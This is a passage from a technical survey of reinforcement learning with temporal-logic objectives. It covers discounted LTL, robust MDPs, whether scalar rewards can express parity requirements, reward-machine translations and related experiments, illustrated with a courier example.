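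The penalty also changes which policy is best. A stronger penalty speeds up learning but moves the result further from the policy with the best average. The sample bound covers only the distance to the penalised solution. The method suits a robot that already has a safe routine for moving around its workspace. It does not apply to environments where a mistake can be irreversible, because its assumption implies that the agent can reach every state from every other.

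### Changing the objective instead

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) keep the formulas of temporal logic but discount their operators. As in de Alfaro's scores for known systems, reaching a goal after n steps is worth λⁿ and staying safe for n steps is worth 1 − λⁿ. The score of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' scores. They prove that policies for this logic can be learned with a PAC guarantee without knowing the transition probabilities, because late events barely affect the score.

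The formulas no longer mean what they do in ordinary LTL, though. "Always stay in the field, and eventually leave it" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL, but with a discount factor of λ = 0.99, an agent can score almost 0.5 by leaving after 69 steps, when the two halves of the formula have nearly equal scores. The best policy therefore has to count to 69, and a larger λ means counting further. If different operators have different discount factors, an optimal policy can need infinite memory.

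Discounting weakens recurring requirements the most. The score of "always eventually depot" is 1 minus the largest penalty for any stretch without a visit. A stretch of m steps that begins at step n has the penalty λⁿ(1 − λᵐ). For a courier that makes its usual tours, the first stretch has the largest penalty at λ = 0.99, and the score is about 0.91. A courier that makes the same tours for 500 steps and then drives into the pit also scores about 0.91, because the endless stretch at the end has a penalty below 0.01. A designer who cares about the first few hundred steps may accept this, but the score no longer captures the requirement that the visits continue.

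*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) discounts by the number of accepting visits instead of the number of steps. This keeps the original goal of satisfying the formula with the highest possible probability. But because waiting is not discounted, the correct lever again gets the full score and the other gets none for every p, so this objective has no PAC guarantee without further assumptions.

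### Planning with what remains unknown

After any finite amount of training, the designer knows each transition probability only to within some margin. A robust MDP represents this margin as a set of possible distributions for each state and action, and an adversary picks one after the agent acts. The agent maximises the success probability it can guarantee.

For the courier, this is the impossibility theorem in another form. If 10,000 trips on a road have all been safe, the risk per trip is at most about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The possible risks then range from 0 to 0.0003, and the adversary can pick the upper end every time. The guaranteed probability of visiting the depot infinitely often on this road is therefore 0, although the probability of surviving the next 100 trips is at least 0.97. More safe trips shrink the interval but never rule out a positive risk. If the designer knows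 that the road has no way into the pit, the only possible risk is 0 and the guaranteed probability is 1.

Asadi and colleagues showed in 2025 how to decide whether an agent can satisfy a parity objective with probability 1 in a robust MDP. Their algorithm uses only the answers to questions such as whether the agent has an action that leads into a given set of states with positive probability, whatever distribution the environment picks. It therefore doesn't need a list of the distributions. For a fixed number of priorities, it takes a polynomial number of steps. It handled examples with thousands of states.

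*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) then gave an algorithm for computing exact probabilities. For a fixed policy of the agent, the algorithm finds the sets of states in which the environment can stay forever and violate the parity objective with probability 1. It then uses a linear program to compute the lowest probability of avoiding these sets, modelling probability as a flow that the environment directs through the states. Policy iteration improves the agent's choices until no further improvement is possible. Both the agent and the environment have optimal positional policies, so an environment that can change the transition probabilities at every step is no more harmful than one that sets them once.

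One can also turn a robust MDP into a stochastic game. If a set of distributions is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners, the environment's moves are the corners, and the environment can produce any other distribution in the set by choosing among them at random. When the model lists all the corners, the game is about as large as the robust MDP, so solving the robust MDP is no harder than solving a stochastic game. But a set with a short description can have exponentially many corners. In the experiments, the direct method scaled much better than solving the game on examples where the number of possible next states grew with the model. Solving the game was faster on a frozen lake example, where that number stayed small.

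The situation is much worse when the agent cannot see the full state. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proved that robust models and stochastic games remain equivalent when the players see only part of the state. The translations are efficient in both directions, so known results about games carry over to robust models. The table shows which questions an algorithm can always answer when the environment sees the full state but the agent does not.

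| Requirement | On every run | With probability 1 | With probability arbitrarily close to 1 | With a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never visit a bad state | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Reach a goal | decidable | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Visit a target infinitely often | decidable | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Visit bad states only finitely often | decidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
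| Parity in general | decidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The decidable cases all take exponential time in the worst case. If the environment's view is limited too, nobody knows whether the probability-1 questions about reaching a goal or visiting a target infinitely often are decidable. In their companion paper on rewards, Latha and colleagues prove that it is also undecidable, under partial observation, whether the expected mean payoff can reach a threshold. These results are more severe than the PAC theorem because they hold even when the designer knows the model exactly.

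### How much the impossibility matters

The theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns guarantees that hold for every environment. Learners fail in environments with events too rare to appear in their data, but such events are often also too rare to matter in a finite period of use. If a courier has made a million training trips without an accident, the risk per trip is at most about three in a million with 95% confidence. The risk of an accident over a working life of 10,000 trips is then at most about 3%, provided that the roads stay the same. "No accident in the next 10,000 trips" is a finitary requirement, so the theorem allows a guarantee for it.

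The calculation is less reassuring when a system runs much longer than it trained. A thousand couriers with the same policy together make ten million trips in their working lives, ten times as many as in training. The same data are then consistent with an average of up to 30 accidents. Engineers of such systems need to know something about the roads that they cannot learn from trips alone, such as whether a barrier separates the roads from the pit.

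Engineers can often tell which transitions are possible from a map, a circuit diagram or a simulator's source code. Confirming that a barrier exists is much easier than estimating a probability of one in a billion, and the end components depend only on which transitions are possible. Samples can then supply the remaining probabilities. Nobody has a list of states to which these theorems could apply for a neural network policy that reads camera images. Tests of such a policy therefore support claims about periods comparable to the tests, but not about its behaviour forever.

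## 2021 to 2026: can a scalar reward say what a parity objective says?

Even with unlimited samples, a learner needs an objective, and most reinforcement learning software accepts only a numerical reward. Many researchers see no real limitation in this. Richard Sutton stated their view in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number (a scalar) that the agent receives at each step. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*, arguing that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. Peter Vamplew and others replied in 2022 that agents need several rewards at once.

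The hypothesis is trivially true if a "goal" is a single positional policy. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with the policy and −1 for every other action, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). But a designer who can write down the policy doesn't need a learner, so the hypothesis matters for goals that describe what should happen without specifying how to achieve it.

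### The conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals of this kind a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the designer always finds the histories it has produced so far at least as good as the other's. The reward r(t) and the discount factor γ(t) may depend only on the latest transition t. Allowing γ(t) = 1 covers long-run averages too, because a policy with a higher average reward eventually has a higher total and keeps it.

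Such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory of rational choice.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good | Pursue two aims that have no common measure |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Any goal whose preferences run in a circle |
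| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change their order | Earn as much as possible with at most a 10% risk of the pit |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Satisfy a requirement first, then earn as much as possible |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by γ(t) | Never do the same thing twice in a row |

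The first four axioms give every history h a utility u(h), with 0 for the empty history, so that the designer always prefers the higher expected utility. Comparing h with the empty history in the fifth axiom then gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the utility of the single transition t. Without the fifth axiom, the designer can still reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility. These rewards add up correctly, but they may depend on the entire past.

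The limit on risk violates independence. Suppose a safe job pays 1, and a dangerous one pays 2 but has a 20% risk of the pit. Only the safe job is within the 10% limit, so the designer prefers it. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier takes the job or stays at home and earns nothing. The dangerous job then has a 10% risk, which is within the limit, and pays 1 on average, compared with 1/2 for the safe one, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints do not fit the hypothesis.

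Ranking a requirement strictly above earnings violates continuity. If A satisfies the requirement and earns 2, B satisfies it and earns 1, and C violates it, then any gamble that could yield C is worse than B, but A for certain is better than B. Mean-payoff parity objectives rank policies this way.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses the first axiom. A designer who encodes a goal as a reward can no longer treat two outcomes as incomparable. Ranking policies by their probability of satisfying a parity objective has the same effect, because it gives every policy a number.

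### What "infinitely often" breaks

"Visit the depot infinitely often" satisfies all five axioms if we apply them to infinite runs. Give each run a utility of 1 if it satisfies the objective and 0 otherwise, so that expected utility is the probability of success. Because the objective is prefix-independent, an extra step at the start never changes the utility, and the fifth axiom holds with γ(t) = 1. But the equation above gives r(t) = 0 for every transition, so all runs have the same total reward and the reward contains no information about the goal.

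The goal instead breaks the assumption that preferences between finite histories can express it. Suppose they could, and let P be any courier that visits the depot infinitely often. A second courier, Q, stays in the field until the designer prefers P's history so far to Q's. This moment must come, because a courier that stayed in the field forever would violate the objective and so have to rank below P. Q then visits the depot, returns to the field and waits for the next such moment.

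Q also visits the depot infinitely often, so it should rank as high as P. But it does not rank as high, because the designer prefers P's history at infinitely many moments. The argument covers utilities that depend on the whole history, so more memory would not help. It also works for long-run averages if Q waits in the field until its average falls clearly below P's.

Therefore, no reward can rank all policies as a parity objective does. A designer can still impose the weaker condition that every policy with the highest reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective.

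### Tasks that defeat a reward without memory

David Abel and others showed in 2021 that some simple tasks have no suitable reward if the reward depends only on the current state and action. In an example adapted from theirs, a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and switches on either a red or a blue lamp in each. The designer accepts the two positional policies that use different colours in the two rooms and rejects the two that use the same colour in both.

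Each policy's score is the sum of a contribution from the first room and one from the second. Each of the four possible contributions occurs once in the scores of the two acceptable policies and once in those of the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. This holds for both discounted and average reward. Only one bit of memory is needed to solve the problem, because the designer can then reward the robot whenever the lamp differs from the previous one.

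Their other kind of example concerns what an agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Suppose the designer accepts a courier only if it stays in the field and would brake if it reached the edge of the pit. A courier that stays in the field never reaches the edge, so its history is the same whether or not it would brake there. Neither a reward nor a parity objective can distinguish the two cases, and Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption for this reason.

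In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that memoryless rewards cannot express some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. The 10% limit on the risk of the pit is a simple multi-objective task because it involves both earnings and safety.

Bowling and colleagues give an example of a risk-sensitive task in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 1/4. Choosing the opposite of the first payment gives a total of 1 with no variance. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but it requires remembering the first payment. A memoryless reward always has an optimal policy without memory, so it cannot express this preference unless the model's state includes the first payment.

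Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does. For example, a designer might want the courier always to have a way back to the depot. The courier can produce the same run on two maps, only one of which has a way back. A reward chosen before the map is known gives both runs the same score. LTL and parity objectives are also evaluated on single runs, so they have the same limitation.

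### Four formalisms compared

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The rankings cover all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state.

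Their list includes reward machines, which are finite automata that read the run and issue rewards. A reward can therefore depend on a bounded memory of the past. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and others introduced them in 2018. Subramani and colleagues assume that the rewards are discounted. Such machines can express every objective that memoryless discounted rewards can, because a machine with one state issues memoryless rewards. Otherwise, none of the four formalisms below can express everything that another can.

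| Objective | Limitation | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward without memory | Reward ignores the past | Different lamps above equal lamps |
| Discounted reward machine | A small change in the policy causes only a small change in the score | No risk of the pit above every positive risk, with all positive risks equal |
| LTL | A run scores only 0 or 1 | Three deterministic routes ranked good, better and best on a map without chance |
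| Average reward without memory | Only the long run counts | A detour around a forbidden room above a single passage through it |

The ranking by risk of the pit shows how the proofs work. If a courier in the field drives into the pit with probability p at each step, its long-run average reward and its probability of staying out of the pit both drop to 0 as soon as p is positive, as on the icy road. Average reward and LTL can therefore produce this ranking. A discounted score can't, because it changes continuously with p, so if it is the same for all positive p, it is also the same at p = 0.

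An arbitrary function from runs to numbers can produce every ranking that these four formalisms can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that objectives this general are intractable to optimise. Even these functions cannot express "succeed with probability at least 1/2, and treat anything above that as equally good", because a higher probability of success would still give a higher expected score.

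They compare whole rankings because training often stops before it finds an optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. Their negative results also apply when policies can use memory, but some of their positive results do not. A designer who cares only about the final optimum can use a much weaker translation.

### A translation that preserves the optimum

Alur, Bansal and colleagues had left open whether average rewards can preserve optimal policies for every ω-regular requirement. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* showed that memoryless rewards cannot, but rewards from a reward machine can.

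The counterexample is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. At home it can stay or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive back. After its one visit, a successful car stays at home forever, so its average reward is the reward for staying. A car that never visits the station has the same average, whatever rewards the designer chooses. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, because every move in this example is deterministic.

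Recurring requirements can cause the same difficulty. The courier with two depots cannot succeed with a deterministic positional policy, but every memoryless average reward has an optimal policy of this kind. An agent that maximises the reward may therefore violate the requirement.

For the positive result, suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The construction forms the product of the environment and a deterministic automaton and finds the product's accepting end components. Rewarding every step inside one of these components would not be enough. For "visit the depot infinitely often", the field and the depot together form an accepting component, but a courier that stayed in the field forever would get the full reward without meeting the objective.

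The construction therefore picks accepting components with exactly one permitted action in each state. Every accepting component contains a component of this kind. With a parity condition, for example, we can choose a state with the smallest priority, which is even, and in every other state permit only one action that may bring the agent closer to the chosen state. An agent that follows these actions returns to the chosen state infinitely often with probability 1.

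The reward machine tracks the automaton's state and gives a reward of 1 for each step in a chosen component. If the agent takes any other action there, the machine moves to a dead state and gives 0 from then on. When a state belongs to several chosen components, the machine uses the first on a fixed list. An agent that avoids the dead state can move to a component earlier on the list but never to a later one, so it eventually settles in one.

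The courier's permitted actions are driving to the depot and driving back. A courier that shuttles forever has an average of 1, and one that stays in the field even once has an average of 0.

The proof shows that a policy's expected average reward is at most its probability of satisfying the requirement. A run has an average reward of 1 only if the agent eventually follows the permitted actions forever, and such a run satisfies the requirement with probability 1. All other runs have an average reward of 0.

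Conversely, runs that satisfy the requirement reach a chosen component with probability 1. If a policy switches to the permitted actions when it first reaches one, its average is at least its original probability of success. The best average therefore equals the best probability, and every policy within ε of the best average is also within ε of the best probability.

The translation can completely change the ranking of other policies. The courier that goes eight steps between visits satisfies the requirement, but its average under the translation is 0, the same as a courier that never visits the depot. The translation rewards one way of satisfying the requirement and scores the others as failures. If the designer also values time in the field, the rewarded policy is the worst possible choice, because constant shuttling earns nothing there.

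In this construction, the reward machine must also read the agent's states and actions to check whether the agent takes the permitted action. Alur and colleagues had proved that no such translation exists if the machine reads only labels such as "depot" or "field".

### When the transitions are unknown

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also stores the set of transitions that have occurred so far and computes the components as if those were the only transitions. It replaces the dead state with a flag, which it raises when the agent deviates from the instructions. It lowers the flag when a transition occurs for the first time, because the old instructions may have been wrong.

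There are finitely many transitions, so this set eventually stops growing. An agent that keeps taking the permitted actions will, with probability 1, observe every possible outcome of those actions. If an outcome leads out of the supposed component, the machine corrects its list. So if the reward stays at 1 forever, the component is, with probability 1, a real accepting component. The rest of the proof is the same.

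The drawback is that the machine is very large. With three states and three actions, there are 27 conceivable transitions and about 134 million sets of them, before counting the automaton's states. If the transitions are known, the machine is only about as large as the automaton.

In each round k = 1, 2, 3, …, the learning procedure runs an existing algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². If the averages of two policies differ by Δ, their discounted sums differ by about kΔ, plus an amount that stays bounded. This gap eventually exceeds the tolerance of 1/k, so from some round on, every successful run returns a policy with the best average.

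The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, the learner therefore finds an optimal policy every time, without any assumption about the structure of the MDP. But the PAC results imply that nobody can say in advance which round that will be, and the number of samples needed per round grows quickly. By the earlier sample bound for discounted reward, round 100 needs on the order of ten billion samples for each state and action. Reusing samples from earlier rounds would save some of this work.

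### Learning in one lifetime

Kazemi and colleagues use much smaller reward machines for a narrower class of problems. They presented the method in 2022 and extended it in a journal version in March 2026. Their agent learns during a single run and is never reset to its starting point.

The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The courier's map qualifies if we remove the pit. The requirement must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that some run satisfies it and any such run still satisfies it after we add any finite beginning. "Eventually depot", "always eventually depot" and "requests eventually stop" all qualify, but "never enter the pit" and "every request is eventually granted" do not. The designer can weaken the last requirement to "from some point on, every request is eventually granted", which qualifies.

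In a communicating environment, the best probability of satisfying such a requirement is either 0 or 1. The obvious reward of 1 for every accepting transition is then much safer. It failed earlier because a policy could give up some chance of ever accepting in order to accept more often. An agent that can always go back and try again doesn't face this trade-off.

The automaton remains a difficulty because, for "either a eventually holds forever, or a eventually fails forever", it may have to commit to one alternative and be unable to change later. The product is then no longer communicating, even though the environment is. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the agent. Finitely many resets do not affect whether the requirement is met, because it allows any finite beginning.

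Resetting forever would be harmful, so each reset carries a penalty. If a policy resets once every 50 steps, a penalty of 50 or more makes its average negative, while a policy that stops resetting has an average of at least 0. A large enough penalty therefore rules out endless resets for every positional policy on the product, but not for policies with unlimited memory, which can wait longer and longer between resets so that the penalties' effect on the average shrinks to zero.

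The agent learns by differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount factor with a running estimate of the average reward. At each step it compares the reward received with this estimate and corrects both the estimate and the value of the action it took. Designers no longer have to choose a discount factor, but the size of the penalty also depends on the environment, and it ranged from 1 to 150 in the experiments.

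### Putting the requirement before the reward

The journal version also covers agents that must maximise the probability of satisfying the requirement and, among the policies that do so, maximise a separate average reward. This is the ranking that violates continuity. A single reward can still work here because the best probability is 0 or 1, so the designer never has to weigh a slightly lower probability against a higher average reward.

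The reward machine has an extra bit, which is normally 0. While the bit is 0, the agent collects its ordinary rewards, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, every step carries a penalty. The bit returns to 0 when the agent makes an accepting transition. The agent can also reset the bit itself, but it then receives a large penalty.

A courier would normally stay in the field and drive to the depot whenever the bit switches. The bit switches after 1/β steps on average, so the courier's average reward is about 1/(1 + 2β), or 0.98 for β = 0.01. In general, a small enough β and large enough penalties bring the average reward as close to the best possible as the designer likes, with finite memory.

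Kazemi and colleagues lower β towards 0 while the agent runs so that it reaches the best average exactly. Their theorem requires only that β tend to 0, which doesn't guarantee that the courier keeps visiting the depot. If β is 1/n² at step n, the probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the bit switches only finitely often and the courier eventually stops visiting the depot. If β is 1/n, the sum is infinite, so the visits continue while their share of the time tends to 0.

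### The experiments

Kazemi and colleagues first tested their method without resetting the environment. They compared it with the rewards of Hahn and colleagues, which end runs at random, and those of Bozkurt and colleagues, which use two discount factors. For each method, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for ten million steps with each combination. The new method succeeded with at least some settings on every example, while on many examples neither older method succeeded with any.

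They then let the older methods return to the starting state and tuned all three by hand. The table lists training times in seconds for five of the ten models.

| Model | States in the product | Average reward, no resets | Random endings, with resets | Two discount factors, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
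| Adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| Double grid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| Busy ring, larger version | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest on three of the ten models and tied on a fourth. It was the slowest on the two largest, so its main advantage is that it can learn where resets are impossible.

They tested the combined objective on seven models whose products had between 8 and 896 states. The agent satisfied the requirement with probability 1 on all seven after at most two seconds of training. Its average reward was 0.999 on the one model where the optimum is 1. The optimum on the other six is 0, and the agent's average reward was within 0.004 of it on five and −0.1 on the sixth.

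These are again small problems, and the method requires that the agent be able to recover from any mistake. The 2024 translation does not have this restriction and covers every ω-regular requirement. However, it generally needs a vastly larger machine, and its learning procedure relies on a simulator.

### Reward as the goal or as a tool

A defender of the reward hypothesis can cite the 2024 translation as strong support. If rewards can depend on a finite memory, maximising average reward is enough to find an optimal policy for any LTL formula. The lamp task and the petrol station are then no longer counterexamples. This is a good reply to the claim that a reward maximiser can never pursue a long-run requirement.

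It doesn't show that the reward states the goal well. A designer can check the sentence "Visit the petrol station exactly once", but not a machine that tracks sets of observed transitions. Many researchers therefore write the requirement in logic and let a program produce the reward, much as a compiler produces machine instructions from source code. This seems better when the goal is a requirement on events.

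These translations, however, preserve only the optimal and near-optimal policies, whereas a compiler must preserve what a program does. Partly trained agents may be far from optimal, so the side effects of a particular translation still matter. Logic is also a poor way to state some goals. "Use as little energy as possible" is naturally expressed as a number to minimise, but a formula can only divide runs into those that use little enough energy and those that do not.

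When people can judge behaviour but cannot write down the goal, designers often train a model to predict a reward from human judgements. Subramani and colleagues point out that many of these models assign a number to each transition separately. Such a model cannot represent the lamp task, however many judgements it is trained on, unless the state includes the previous lamp.

Neither approach corrects a wrong requirement. For example, a reward that faithfully encodes "every request is eventually granted" will not discourage an arbiter from doubling each client's waiting time.

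Wrong labels are equally serious, and objectives about the limit can magnify small errors. Suppose a sensor in the field wrongly reports "depot" once in a million steps. A courier that never leaves the field then satisfies "always eventually depot" with probability 1, according to its labels. If each reported visit earned a reward of 1 instead, the false reports would raise the courier's average reward per step by only a millionth. If a sensor wrongly reports "pit" at the same rate, every courier eventually violates "never enter the pit" according to its labels. Every policy then succeeds with probability 0, so the learner has no reason to avoid the real pit.
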